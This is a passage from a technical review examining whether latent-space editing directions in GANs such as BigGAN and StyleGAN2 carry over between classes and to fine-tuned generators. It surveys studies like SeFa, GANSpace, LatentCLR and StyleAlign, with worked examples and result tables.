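The model assumes that the classifier's normal points along b_A, although the classifier has only yes/no labels. Li, Artemiou and Li (2011) support this assumption in *Principal support vector machines for linear and nonlinear sufficient dimension reduction*. They prove that if a score depends on the input only through one direction, and the inputs are normally distributed, the normal of the best separating boundary lies along that direction. The proof also covers groups that leave out the middle of the ranking, as InterFaceGAN's do, and extends to any convex penalty, including the one in logistic regression. Their version of the SVM measures the length of the normal relative to the spread of the inputs,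 but this makes no difference for codes in Z, which spread equally in all directions.

The score may even be a curved function of b·z. *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models* (2016) shows similarly that ordinary linear regression recovers the direction from normal inputs as long as the score and b·z are correlated. The exception is a score that rises or falls equally on both sides of the middle. "Looks straight at the camera" is probably such an attribute, because turning the head either way lowers the score. The two groups then have the same average code, so a linear fit finds no direction, even though the generator may represent head pose cleanly.

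These results assume unlimited data. With 512 dimensions and a finite sample, noise moves the fitted direction away from the true one. If the labels are perfect, and one splits 1,000 codes at the median score and subtracts the mean of the lower half from the mean of the upper half, the fitted direction has an expected cosine of about 0.75 with the true direction. Two classes with exactly the same b would then yield fitted directions with a cosine of only about 0.56. With the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest of 500,000 codes, as in InterFaceGAN, the cosine with the true direction rises to about 0.998. A moderate cosine between directions from two classes may therefore be due to small samples.

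### The chance level

Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. For a unit direction n and a random latent code z in d dimensions, n·z typically has a magnitude of about 1 and z has a length of about √d, so the cosine between them typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 0.04 for 512 dimensions. If each class used the latent code in a way unrelated to the others, a direction taken from another class would have about 4% of the maximum possible effect, and half the time it would act in reverse.

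The two-dimensional example is misleading here because random vectors in a plane often have large cosines. BigGAN's code has 120 to 160 numbers, depending on the version, which gives an intermediate chance level of 0.08 to 0.09. The level is 0.22 for directions confined to one 20-number piece of the code. In StyleGAN's W space, unrelated attributes can also have cosines above 0.04, because a minority of directions hold most of the variation.

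A borrowed direction that keeps half of its effect therefore keeps far more than it would by chance in all of these spaces except the plane, so something must have aligned the vectors b_y.

### Shared codes and shared weights

A direction from one class may act on another because training draws the code z independently of the label, so every class receives the same range of codes. Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, trained early class-conditional generators for ImageNet this way. When they kept z fixed and switched between eight kinds of bird, the position, layout and background stayed much the same. Their evidence is a grid of images from closely related classes, and each network covered only ten classes.

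Independent codes make it possible to compare classes, but they don't align the vectors. Normally distributed codes have the same distribution after any rotation. If the codes were rotated differently for each class before entering a trained generator, each class would still produce the same distribution of pictures. The discriminator receives pictures and labels but no codes, so the training loss would not change. Yet every b_y would point in a new direction, and transfer would disappear. The GAN objective alone therefore gives no reason to expect transfer, so the explanation has to lie in the structure of the network or the course of training.

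Weight sharing is the more promising explanation. Brock and colleagues report 70.4 million parameters for the generator of the 128×128 BigGAN. Each class has only 128 parameters of its own, the numbers in its embedding. Across 1,000 classes that makes 128,000, or about 0.2% of the total. Specifying an arbitrary rotation of a 120-number code would take 7,140 parameters per class. The embedding influences many layers, so the network could still rotate codes to some extent, but it has few class-specific parameters for learning a separate arrangement for each class. Learning one set of weights that enlarges objects and using it for both dogs and buses takes fewer parameters.

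Dumoulin, Shlens and Kudlur (2016), in *A Learned Representation For Artistic Style*, found that shared weights can also be reused this way in a different kind of network, one that repaints photographs in the style of a painting. Their network learned 32 styles and used about 99.8% of its parameters for all of them. To add a painting by Monet, they froze the shared weights and trained only the parameters specific to the new style. After 5,000 updates, the results were comparable to those of a separate network trained from scratch for 40,000. The shared weights evidently contained operations useful for a painting they had never been trained on.

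None of this proves that weight sharing causes transfer in image generators. A direct test would be to train two generators, one with an extra matrix for each class that could rotate the codes, and compare the angles between the vectors b_y. None of the studies discussed here ran this test. A generator fine-tuned from another inherits its weights, so a similar explanation may apply to transfer between those two generators.

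### Conditional batch normalisation

In BigGAN, the class embedding acts largely through conditional batch normalisation. Ordinary batch normalisation takes each channel x, subtracts its mean μ over a batch of pictures and divides by its standard deviation σ. It then multiplies the result by a gain γ and adds a bias β. The conditional version lets the gain and bias depend on the label:

output = γ_y (x − μ)/σ + β_y

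Dumoulin and colleagues used the same formula for painting styles, computing the mean and standard deviation over a single picture. They suggested that the shared weights might contain "elements of style", which each painting's gains and biases strengthen or suppress, but they did not test this.

Applied to classes, the idea fits the linear model well. Suppose the attribute score is the sum of two features, each of which depends on one latent number:

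s = c_y + 3γ₁z₁ + 4γ₂z₂

With both gains at 1, b is (3, 4), as in class A. Gains of 4/3 and 3/4 produce class B, and setting both gains to 0.1 produces class C. Class D needs a gain of −3/4 on the second feature, which would reverse that feature's sign. BigGAN's gains are centred at 1, so mild rescaling as in class B should be easier to learn than a reversal. If both gains are positive, b·b_A = 9γ₁ + 16γ₂ is also positive, so the borrowed direction pushes the score the right way in this example.

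The bias only changes c_y here, but in BigGAN a strongly negative bias can also switch a feature off for one class, because the network sets negative values to zero after the normalisation. An edit that relies on that feature then does nothing for that class.

The latent code enters through the same route. As *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes, BigGAN splits z into equal chunks, joins each chunk to the class embedding and passes the result to one residual block, a group of layers. A linear map then turns this joint vector into gains and biases. For the chunk z_i and the embedding e_y,

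γ = 1 + Uz_i + Ve_y

where the matrices U and V are the same for all classes. A step αn changes the gains by αUn_i, where n_i is the part of n that falls in this chunk. The change doesn't depend on the label or on the starting code. BigGAN-deep, a later design with more layers, skips the splitting and gives all of z, with the embedding, to every block. The sum has the same form, so the same conclusion holds.

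The picture may still change more in one class than in another, because the gains multiply features that differ between classes. If a channel responds to fur, a higher gain on it will alter a dog but probably not a teapot. This may be why Brock and colleagues found that greyscale depends on both the code and the class.

### Directions computed from the weights

If a step has the same effect on the first layer for every class, one can look for directions in that layer's weights, without pictures, attribute labels or a classifier. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, do this with a method called SeFa. They write the first operation on the code as

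h = Az + a

where A is a matrix of weights and a is a constant vector. Replacing z with z + αn adds αAn to h, whatever z was. SeFa looks for the unit vectors n that make ‖An‖² as large as possible, on the assumption that a large change in h will be a visible change in the picture. The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. Where the code enters at several layers, SeFa stacks the matrices of those layers into one.

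For BigGAN, Shen and Zhou compute directions using only the weights that act on z, not those that act on the class embedding, so the directions cannot depend on the class. They apply the same directions to images from several ImageNet categories and conclude that the directions generalise. The edited images are encouraging, but Shen and Zhou do not report measurements for each class.

Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020), in *GAN "Steerability" without Optimization*, also compute directions from the weights. One of their methods takes the singular vectors of A, which for a single layer are the same as SeFa's eigenvectors. Another starts from a chosen change, such as a zoom. BigGAN's first layer produces a 4×4 grid of features, and enlarging this grid has roughly the same effect as enlarging the picture. Let P be the matrix that performs the zoom on the grid. Random codes average to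 zero, so the average grid is a, and the zoom should change it by (P − I)a, where I is the identity matrix. The direction whose effect Aq comes closest to this change is

q = (AᵀD²A)⁻¹AᵀD²(P − I)a

The diagonal matrix D sets the weight of each grid position. A shift to the right, for example, leaves the leftmost column undefined, so D gives that column zero weight.

Whether q is independent of the class depends on the architecture. If the first layer also receives the class embedding, then

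h = Az + Ce_y + a

with another weight matrix C. The step still adds αAn for every class, so SeFa's directions stay the same. But the average grid is now Ce_y + a, which differs between classes, and the best zoom direction differs with it. Brock and colleagues list the embedding among the inputs to the first layer of both BigGAN and BigGAN-deep, while at least one public implementation of the original BigGAN leaves it out. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues call their directions "class-agnostic". For the zoom formula, this holds by construction only where the first layer receives no label.

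The same equation explains a result in *GANSpace*, which applies principal component analysis to the first-layer features of BigGAN-deep and finds identical components for the classes compared. Within one class, Ce_y + a is constant, and principal component analysis subtracts the mean, so only the variation from Az remains. The components therefore had to be identical, apart from sampling noise, and their match is no evidence of transfer. The visible effects are better evidence because they depend on the whole network. Component 6 acted as a zoom in every class tested, but a later component that made pictures bluer could correspond to winter in one class and night in another.

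Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues saw similar differences, such as directions that switch between day and night in one class and change the background in another. They chose to show only directions with the same effect in all classes, so we can't estimate from their pictures what share of directions transfers. They measured their zoom and shift directions on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 30,000 images from each. The changes in object size and position were similar to those from directions that other researchers had learned by optimisation. These figures combine all the classes, so individual classes could have responded weakly.

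They also copied chunks of the code from one BigGAN picture to another. Copying the first chunk transferred pose even between classes. Colour and texture depend on later chunks, and they report copying those only within a class. Together with the winter and night example, this suggests that layout is more widely shared than appearance.

The disadvantage of directions that are independent of class by construction is that nobody chooses which attributes they change. On PGGAN faces, SeFa's pose direction changed the pose score by 0.51, almost as much as InterFaceGAN's 0.53. For eyeglasses, SeFa's best option was its gender direction, which raised the glasses score by only 0.09, compared with 0.24 for InterFaceGAN. Glasses change too little of the picture to rank among the largest variations. A classifier can target such an attribute, but the resulting direction also reflects the class the examples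 came from.

### When the label shifts the codes

One way to get a direction that suits many classes is to pool their codes and fit a single separator. This is fairly safe in Z, because all classes have the same distribution of codes, and the result is roughly an average of the class directions. In learned spaces, the label may shift the codes. For instance, class-conditional versions of StyleGAN feed the label to the mapping network, so the codes w for buses and teapots can have different averages. The term Ce_y has the same effect on the first-layer features of BigGAN-deep. A separator fitted on pooled codes may then learn the class instead of the attribute.

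Suppose the codes have two coordinates. The first determines an object's size within its class, and the second separates the classes, averaging 3 for buses and −3 for teapots. Both have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If 90% of buses and 10% of teapots count as "large", the large group is mostly buses and the small group mostly teapots. The difference between the groups' means is about (0.7, 4.8), which is 82° from the size direction. Moving a teapot's code along this difference would mainly bring it closer to the buses' codes.

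An SVM or logistic regression would give a direction that tilts less toward class, because the fit accounts for the first coordinate's effect within each class. The direction would still tilt somewhat, because class also helps predict the label. The label now depends on two directions, size and class, so the theorem of Li and colleagues no longer identifies the one for size.

Subtracting the average code of each class from its codes before fitting fixes this problem. In the example, both classes are then centred on zero, the second coordinate is unrelated to the label, and the difference of means becomes (0.7, 0), which is exactly the size direction. This difference is small because most buses are still labelled "large" and most teapots "small". Labelling each object as large or small for its own class raises the difference to 1.6, which makes the direction less sensitive to noise.

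Two other methods avoid the problem without an explicit subtraction. *GANSpace* keeps the class fixed while it analyses BigGAN. Plumerault and colleagues compare the code for a picture with the code for a shifted or zoomed version of it, which cancels any offset the two codes share. In a generator without labels, such as the StyleGAN that Yang and colleagues trained on a mixture of rooms, computing the averages requires sorting the pictures by class first.

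Applying the direction requires no class means, so it can be added unchanged to the codes of a held-out class. An image classifier can then check whether an edited teapot is still a teapot. However, subtracting the class means only removes the shift between classes. If the direction of b_y varies between classes, the pooled separator will still be a compromise between those directions, and only fitting a separate one for each class will show that they differ.

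## Tests of transfer across the classes of one generator

BigGAN is well suited to testing transfer because one can find a direction with one class label and then change only the label. A full test would fit a direction on a single class, apply it to other classes, and compare its effect there with the effects of a random direction and of a direction fitted on the target class. No published experiment on BigGAN seems to have done all of this, and most rely on pictures that the researchers selected. Two measured edits on held-out classes, one by locating the object in each picture automatically and the other by asking people to recognise the edit. Neither used a linear classifier to find its directions.

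### Position and size on ten held-out classes

Plumerault and colleagues searched for codes that reproduce shifted and zoomed pictures because it is easier to shift a picture than to locate the object in it. As an object slides across a picture, the pixels change along a curved path, and a direct search for the end point can be very slow. The researchers therefore divided each shift into about ten smaller ones and started each search from the previous solution. They limited the length of the code to that of a typical random code, because unrestricted searches ended at codes that produce unrealistic pictures. They also blurred both pictures before comparing them, because the generator can't match every detail of a texture and an ordinary pixel comparison would have favoured smooth, featureless surfaces. They ignored the strip that a shift leaves empty at the edge, and discarded the tenth of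 the codes that matched worst.

Each remaining code z_t comes with a known shift t from the picture of the original code z₀. The direction u and an increasing curve g then come from a regression that minimises the average squared error in

t = g(u·z_t) − g(u·z₀)

The regression uses the size of each shift, whereas a linear separator is fitted only to two groups.

To test a direction, Plumerault and colleagues drew random codes, set the coordinate along u to a chosen value and left the rest of each code unchanged. They ran the resulting pictures through a saliency detector, a network that marks the pixels of the most prominent object. They took the centre of the marked area as the object's position and the fraction of the picture it covered as the object's size. An object detector could measure these only for the kinds of object it was trained to detect.

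Plumerault and colleagues pooled data from ten ImageNet classes, avoiding labels such as "beach" and "cliff" that don't name an object. Position and size also followed the coordinate along u in the ten held-out classes, except that the measured size stopped following it for very large objects. The researchers attribute this to the saliency detector, which works poorly when an object fills almost the whole picture. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the zoom direction still works at that size.

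This is probably the best evidence that a direction can work on BigGAN classes that weren't used to find it. But the graphs combine the ten test classes, so a class that barely responded would be hard to spot. There is also no comparison with a direction fitted on the test classes themselves, so we can't tell how much of the possible effect the common direction achieved.

Pooling ten classes also makes the test easier than fitting on one. Suppose each class's direction is the sum of a part shared by all classes and an equally long part that is unrelated from class to class. In the linear model, a direction fitted on one class then has half the maximum effect in another class. With ten pooled classes, the unrelated parts largely cancel, and the effect rises to about 67% of the maximum. Even a direction fitted on an unlimited number of other classes would reach only 71%. A direction fitted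 on a single class could therefore transfer much less well than good results with ten classes suggest.

Plumerault and colleagues also found that all three directions have most of their squared length in the first of the code's six parts, which feeds the first layer. This fits the finding of Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues that copying the first chunk of a code carries pose from one class to another. The direction for vertical position also has a noticeable component in a later part. Plumerault and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of their method, because moving a whole picture up or down also moves the horizon, so the fitted direction includes a change of background.

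### Descriptions of one scene applied to another

Position and size are easy to measure but are a small part of what people notice in a picture. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) collected directions for hundreds of words, such as "snow", "festive" and "brighter", and tested whether the directions carry over between scenes. They used four classes of a BigGAN trained on Places: cottages, kitchens, lakes and medinas (here, outdoor markets).

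The researchers first needed directions whose effects people could describe. A random direction usually changes many things at once, so they adjusted 1,280 random directions until each changed the features in one layer of the generator as little as possible. For each direction and each of the four classes, a paid online worker saw a picture before and after the edit and described the main changes, giving 5,120 descriptions. After clean-up, these contained 2,800 distinct terms, of which 1,372 occurred more than once.

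Most descriptions name several changes, for example more snow, a darker sky and a colder look. To obtain one direction per word, the researchers assumed that directions add up, so that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of those for "tall", "red" and "building". Let each row of a matrix D be one of the 1,280 directions. Let W have a row for each description and a column for each word, with a 1 where the description contains the word. The word directions are the rows of

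E = (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹WᵀD

This is ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on long vectors. The strength of the penalty, λ, is set to 100. If a word never occurred with others, its direction would point along the average of the directions that people described with that word. When words occur together, the regression divides the effect among them.

The transfer test used a separate vocabulary for each class, fitted only to descriptions of pictures from that class. All four classes shared the same 1,280 directions, so the held-out information was what people saw when those directions were applied to pictures from the other classes.

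A new group of workers then took a multiple-choice test. Each question showed a picture, a word and four edited versions of the picture. One edit used the direction for the word and the other three used directions for other words. Someone who guessed would be right 25% of the time. In the first version of the test, the picture came from the class that had supplied the vocabulary, but with a new code. In the second, it came from one of the other three classes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

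| Source of the vocabulary | Tested on the same class | Tested on another class |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 60 | 37 |
| Lake | 76 | 39 |
| Medina | 62 | 43 |
| Cottage | 64 | 37 |
| Average | 66 | 39 |

In Schwettmann and colleagues' study, people recognised the concept in other classes 39% of the time on average, and 43% of the time for the best class. They did better than chance by at least 12 percentage points for every source class. Schwettmann and colleagues write that people still recognise the concept "a majority of the time", but their figures contradict this.

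The drop is larger after a rough correction for guessing, which assumes that people either recognise an edit or pick one of the four at random. On that assumption, they recognised about 55% of the edits within a class, where the average score was 66%, and about 19% in other classes, where it was 39%. So roughly a third of the recognisable effect transferred to other classes.

### Which words carried over

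The average was 39%, but results varied widely. Schwettmann and colleagues found that a word transferred best if people had used it for both the source and the target class. The words that transferred well were typically objects and attributes, and every participant recognised one of them. Kitchen words such as "appliances" are unlikely to transfer to lakes, since the generator would have to produce a picture quite unlike any lake it was trained on. In the linear model, such an attribute doesn't vary in the target class, so no other direction could work better.

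Such words lower the average, but they probably don't explain the whole drop between classes. Between 29% and 38% of the repeated terms for each class occur only in that class. If a third of the questions used words foreign to the target class, and people could only guess at those, the remaining words would average about 46%, still far below the 66% within a class. Some words also failed even though people had used them for both classes. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that BigGAN has not completely separated concepts from classes.

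Ambiguous words may explain some of these failures. Making a kitchen brighter may mean adding lamps, while making a cottage brighter probably means stronger sunlight, and these two changes needn't share a direction. Vague words such as "space" were hard to recognise even within a class.

Transfer can go beyond the combinations in the training data. Schwettmann and colleagues used a snow direction from another class to add snow to a market scene in a medina, although they report that the training photographs of medinas contained no snow. The generator had learned to draw snow from other classes, and the edit evidently used that ability by changing the latent code while the label stayed set to "medina". They also used a "spooky" direction from cottages to put an eerie reflection on a lake. Each example is a single picture, so they show that such edits are possible but not how often they work.

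Geometric terms scored lowest in this study, which seems to conflict with the results for position and size. Among the 20 most frequent words for each class, people recognised 79% of attributes within the class, 64% of objects and 47% of geometric terms. For "angle" in kitchens, the figure was 13%, below chance. Differences between the tests probably explain the conflict. Plumerault and colleagues used directions made for one exact shift and measured the position of the object. "Angle" can describe many changes of viewpoint, and the competing edits may also have changed the viewpoint. The low score for geometry is therefore due more to the words than to how BigGAN encodes layout.

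Schwettmann and colleagues also used a linear SVM, but to check whether edits were visible rather than to find directions, as InterFaceGAN does. For each of the 20 most frequent words per class, they generated pictures from 64 codes with the word's direction added, and others with a different word's direction added. They trained an SVM to tell the two sets apart and tested it on a held-out fifth of the pictures. Its average accuracy was between 73% and 80%, depending on the class, compared with 50% for guessing. Each word's score is based on only about 26 test pictures. The accuracy is not evidence about the transfer of linear separators, because the SVM didn't supply any direction and its pictures always came from the class that had supplied the vocabulary.

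The researchers also applied their method to a BigGAN trained on ImageNet, where people chose the right edit about 61% of the time for barns and 62% for lakes. They report no test of transfer between classes for that generator.

### Directions from a single class, judged by eye

Other researchers have taken directions from one ImageNet class and tried them on more distant ones. Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, used the class "bulbul", a songbird, and looked for 32 directions with clearly different effects. Their method needs neither labels nor a classifier. It adds each direction k to a batch of codes and records the change f in the features of an intermediate layer, so that f_i^k is the change that direction k causes for code i. Training then lowers

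−log [ Σ_{j≠i} exp(sim(f_i^k, f_j^k)/τ) / Σ_j Σ_{l≠k} exp(sim(f_i^k, f_j^l)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine between two changes and τ is a constant. The value is low when one direction changes the features of different codes in the same way (numerator) and other directions change them differently (denominator). The formula does not specify attributes such as zoom or background, so a person has to look at the results and name the directions afterwards.

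The directions from bulbuls had recognisable effects in very different classes. In the published pictures, they enlarge a trench coat, rotate a goose, raise the contrast of a volcano, add greenery around a castle and remove the background of a teapot. The direction that makes a bulbul sit on a branch also makes a bulldog sit down or stand up. This is perhaps the most interesting example, because the poses of a bird and a dog have little in common at the pixel level.

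All of this evidence consists of selected pictures. Yüksel and colleagues don't report how many of the 32 directions they tried on other classes or how many failed. Their user study with 100 people used only pictures of bulbuls, the source class, so it didn't test transfer. On average, participants called about 14 of the 32 directions meaningful and answered "maybe" for 10 and "no" for 6. The 82% of directions that Yüksel and colleagues report as meaningful must therefore include most of the "maybe" answers.

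It's also unclear whether every transferred edit used one fixed vector. The simplest of the method's three versions learns a fixed direction, while the other two compute a direction from each code, with a matrix or a small neural network. Yüksel and colleagues note that the fixed version is enough for zoom, rotation and background removal in BigGAN, but they don't state which version produced each transferred edit.

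Training on other classes produced directions that seem specific to those classes. Huskies gave a direction that makes the dog's tongue appear, cheeseburgers one that adds lettuce, barns one that changes the time of day, and necklaces one that changes the necklace's shape. It is obvious why adding lettuce would be specific to cheeseburgers, since volcanoes don't contain lettuce. The evidence that the time-of-day direction is specific to barns is weaker, because time of day also varies in images of castles and volcanoes. The researchers show these directions only on their source classes, so we don't know what they would do elsewhere. Each run also keeps only 32 directions, so a direction's absence from one run is weak evidence that the class lacks it.

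*Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024) reports a later test of the same kind, between much more similar classes. Five directions found on golden retrievers all had the expected effects on a husky. The evidence is one starting picture, and both classes are dogs of similar size and shape, so the result predicts little about transfer to very different classes such as teapots.

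*GANSpace* has a better comparison between distant classes. It replaced the part of the code that enters BigGAN's later layers and kept the part that enters the earlier ones. The same replacement changed the colour and texture of a dog and a church in similar ways. This qualifies the idea that classes share layout more than appearance, since broad qualities such as tint may carry over too.

### One direction used on 250 classes

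Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, made practical use of a single direction in many classes. They trained 120 directions together with a second network, the reconstructor, which receives a picture before and after an edit and predicts which direction caused the change and how large the step was. Training adjusts both the directions and the reconstructor, whose task is easiest when each direction has a distinctive effect.

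One of the resulting directions turns the background white and leaves the object almost unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used it to produce training data for saliency detection. They generated a picture, moved its code along this direction, and counted every pixel brighter than 95% of the maximum as background. This gave them a mask of the object in each picture without manual labeling. They did this for 250 ImageNet classes, which they chose because an image classifier often predicted them for the photographs in the benchmark.

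A segmentation network trained on these pictures and masks was competitive on real photographs with other methods that had used only image labels. Its masks differed from those drawn by people by 0.099 on average, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst score). If the direction had failed in most of the 250 classes, the training masks would probably have been too poor to produce this result.

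This measures transfer only indirectly. Voynov and Babenko removed masks that covered less than 5% or more than half of the picture, which must have hidden some failures. A segmentation network can also learn from masks that are partly wrong. Most importantly, they didn't set any classes aside when they learned the directions. Their result is good evidence that one vector can work for many classes, but it doesn't show that a vector found on one class would work for others.

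In their study, eleven assessors with a background in machine learning judged whether each direction had a consistent, easily interpreted effect. They accepted 69% of the learned directions and 19% of random ones, but 84% of the accepted random directions were zooms, so about one random direction in six looked like a consistent zoom. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues also found zoom in a random direction, mixed with rotation and changes of background. An object growing larger in the picture is therefore weak evidence of transfer unless random directions of the same length do clearly worse.

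The assessors also accepted 66% of the directions that change one number of the code, nearly the same share as for the learned directions. A likely reason is that each number enters BigGAN at a single layer, while a random direction affects all layers. Of the accepted single-number directions, 17% changed geometry, or about one in six, which is also the share of the code that enters the first layer.

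### The missing test of a linear separator

The simplest test of transfer would be to fit a linear SVM to the latent codes of one BigGAN class and measure how well its normal edits another class. None of these experiments does this, and there appears to be no published measurement of it. The nearest example is an interactive tool for artists. The user sorts generated pictures from one scene category into two groups, the tool fits a linear SVM to their codes, and the user can then apply the normal to other categories. Sample pictures show plausible results for qualities such as how full a scene looks, but there is no count of successes and failures.

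Yang and colleagues came close from another side. They fitted SVMs for scene attributes to the codes of a BigGAN trained on Places and measured the resulting edits, which worked best when they moved the code at only the upper six of its twelve layers. They did not hold out any class. Their method would nevertheless suit a transfer test. They fitted each SVM much as InterFaceGAN does, but with only the 2,000 highest-scoring and 2,000 lowest-scoring codes. Then they moved 1,000 new codes by a fixed step of length 2 along the normal n and scored the pictures again:

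Δs = average of max(F(G(z + 2n)) − F(G(z)), 0)

The second scoring was necessary because high accuracy on the latent codes does not guarantee that the direction can edit the attribute. In a StyleGAN that generates bedrooms, an SVM for "railroad" reached an accuracy of 72.3%, although bedrooms contain no railways. The attribute classifier gives every picture some score F, and an SVM can partly predict even meaningless differences between scores.

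A transfer test would fit the SVM on codes from one class and measure the change in score on another. The formula counts every decrease as zero, so a direction that raises the score for half of the pictures and lowers it equally for the other half still gets a positive result. The test would therefore need to use the plain average change, which would be zero in that case and negative for a direction that lowers the score. A second SVM, fitted on the target class, would serve as a benchmark.

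With 2,000 codes from each extreme, sampling noise would hardly matter. If the SVM directions for two classes clearly differed, the cause would be the generator or the attribute classifier. The classifier is the harder problem because it has to score the attribute equally well on both classes, which is easy for brightness but much less so for "sitting" in birds and bulldogs.

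## Transfer to generators fine-tuned on a new kind of image

Nobody seems to have measured how well the direction from a linear separator for one BigGAN class edits images of another, but researchers have tried such directions on fine-tuned generators. In *StyleAlign*, Wu, Nitzan and colleagues (2021) used directions found on human faces with InterFaceGAN's method, unchanged, to edit cartoons, painted portraits, dogs, churches and bedrooms.

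Each kind of image has its own generator, a child model fine-tuned from a parent StyleGAN2 that was trained on the FFHQ photographs of human faces. The child is trained with the ordinary GAN objective, which doesn't reward keeping the parent's attribute directions. According to the *StyleAlign* code page, the dog, cat and wild-animal models came from the public release of StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for small datasets.

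These target classes are held out more strictly than those in BigGAN, which had trained on all its classes before anyone looked for directions. The face generator had never trained on images of dogs or churches. However, the fine-tuned generator started from the face generator's weights, so it may have learned to generate dogs by adapting the features that the original directions already controlled.

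### From cartoons to bedrooms

To compare a parent with its children, Wu, Nitzan and colleagues ran a photograph of a person through an encoder, gave the resulting code to each generator and applied the same edit in all of them. The SVM directions for pose, age and gender lie in W. The other edits used single channels of StyleSpace, or directions from StyleCLIP, a method that derives a direction from a text description. The table lists the published results for each kind of image:

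| Target images | SVM directions that worked | Results with other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon faces | pose, age, gender | fringe, smile, gaze, hairstyle and angry expression worked |
| Painted portraits | pose, age, gender | same as for cartoons |
| Dogs | pose | eye size, hair colour, curliness and hair length worked; glasses, lipstick and beard had no effect |
| Churches | pose | black hair darkened the building; most others had no effect |
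| Bedrooms, via dogs | pose | none shown |

"Via dogs" means that the face model was fine-tuned on dogs, and the resulting model was then fine-tuned on bedrooms. The face model's pose direction still rotated the view of the room.

Some controls changed different features in dogs than in people. The control for human hair colour changed the colour of the fur, the one for curliness made the fur curlier, and the one for hair length changed the length of the ears.

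None of the edits of dogs, churches and bedrooms, including those in the appendix, use the gender or age direction. The study therefore leaves open whether a separator for human gender changes an animal's face. The result would also be hard to judge, since few people can tell a dog's sex from its face.

The evidence for pose gets weaker as the new images differ more from the original ones. For churches and bedrooms, it consists of two examples each, without a comparison with random directions. That comparison matters because in BigGAN about one random direction in six looked like a consistent zoom. A direction for beards changed the number of trees around a church to some extent, but this doesn't count as transfer because trees aren't analogous to beards in any useful sense.

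Several other papers report the same result for faces in a new style. *Towards Diverse and Faithful One-shot Adaption of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) adapts a face generator to the style of a single picture, and InterFaceGAN directions from the original generator still edit the adapted faces. *One-Shot Adaptation of GAN in Just One CLIP* (2022) does the same with StyleCLIP directions. *StyleGAN-NADA* (2021) adapts a generator using only a text description of the new domain, and editing methods made for the source generator still work without retraining. *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022) extends the finding to StyleGAN3, a later architecture. All of this evidence consists of pictures. Adaptation to one picture or phrase is also usually short, so the adapted generator has less opportunity to lose the old directions than one trained on thousands of dog pictures.

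### What fine-tuning changes

To find out why the directions still work after fine-tuning, Wu, Nitzan and colleagues divided StyleGAN2 into four parts: the mapping network, which turns z into w; the affine layers, which turn w into style values; the convolutions, which build the image; and the layers that convert the result to colour. They then reset one part of a fine-tuned child model at a time to its parent's weights and observed how the images changed.

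Resetting the convolutions had by far the largest effect and altered both content and structure. Resetting the mapping network made only a subtle difference, even for dogs. Resetting the affine and colour layers had an intermediate effect, and these layers had changed more in the dog model than in the cartoon model.

If the mapping network hardly changes, the same random input z should give nearly the same w in both models. The researchers tested this with 100,000 random inputs and found that each coordinate of w changed on average by 0.033 for cartoons, 0.057 for portraits, and between 0.141 and 0.172 for dogs, cats and wild animals. For a second face model trained independently, the average change was 0.391. So the cartoon and face models practically share one space W. This is less true of the dog model, whose codes moved about 40% as far as those of the unrelated model. When a picture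 of a dog was translated into one of a wild animal, reusing its code in W also produced wrong colours, whereas reusing its code in Z did not.

A shared mapping explains why one random input gives corresponding pictures in parent and child, but it can't by itself explain why directions transfer. An edit in W happens after the mapping network has done its work. The next step is an affine layer,

s = Aw + a

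where s contains the style values. This has the same form as the first layer in SeFa, so a step αn changes s by αAn. In the child, whose matrix is A′, the change is αA′n. If A′ is close to A, the edit adjusts the same channels by nearly the same amounts. What those channels then draw depends on the child's convolutions, which are the part that changed most.

The explanation therefore has to include how the convolutions changed. Wu, Nitzan and colleagues tracked the images produced from individual random inputs as the dog model trained. Over about the first 16 epochs, human hair gradually turned into dog ears, and the nose and mouth turned into a muzzle, while the pose mostly stayed the same. Later training mainly improved image quality. Training apparently reuses a channel's existing visual feature when the new images contain something similar, which would explain how a hair-length control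 became an ear-length control.

Pose may survive so well partly because it depends mainly on StyleGAN's earliest layers, and the coarsest convolutions changed least. When the researchers reset the dog model's convolutions at one resolution at a time, the images changed by 0.156 on a measure of visible difference for the 4×4 layer and by 0.355 to 0.440 for the others. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference because StyleGAN2 has one main convolution at 4×4 and two at every higher resolution.

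Resetting a part shows how much its changes matter to the finished child, but not whether training needed to change it. Alanov, Titov and colleagues (2022), in *StyleDomain*, turned the experiment around and trained only one part at a time. For new styles of human face, such as sketches or Pixar characters, training the affine layers alone worked about as well as training the whole generator when a text described the style. With a reference picture, the results matched the style less closely but were more varied. The researchers then went further and kept every weight of the face generator fixed. They learned only one vector Δs, with about 6,000 numbers, and added it to the style values of every picture:

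s = Aw + a + Δs

This vector also sufficed to change the style, and they could set 80% of its numbers to zero without much loss.

For such styles, the new domain can be a direction in the old generator, much as "bedroom" was a direction in the StyleGAN that Yang and colleagues trained on mixed rooms. An attribute edit adds αAn to the same sum, so it makes the same change to the style values with or without Δs. This helps explain why an age direction still works on a face that has moved slightly towards the Pixar style.

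Dogs are different. Alanov and colleagues measured the quality of the generated dogs with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better:

| Part trained on dogs | Trainable numbers | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Whole generator | 30.3 million | 20.3 |
| Convolutions | 23.6 million | 19.7 |
| Affine layers and part of one convolution block | 5.1 million | 18.6 |
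| Affine layers | 4.6 million | 70.1 |
| One vector added to the style values | 6,000 | 75.8 |
| Mapping network | 2.1 million | 208.2 |

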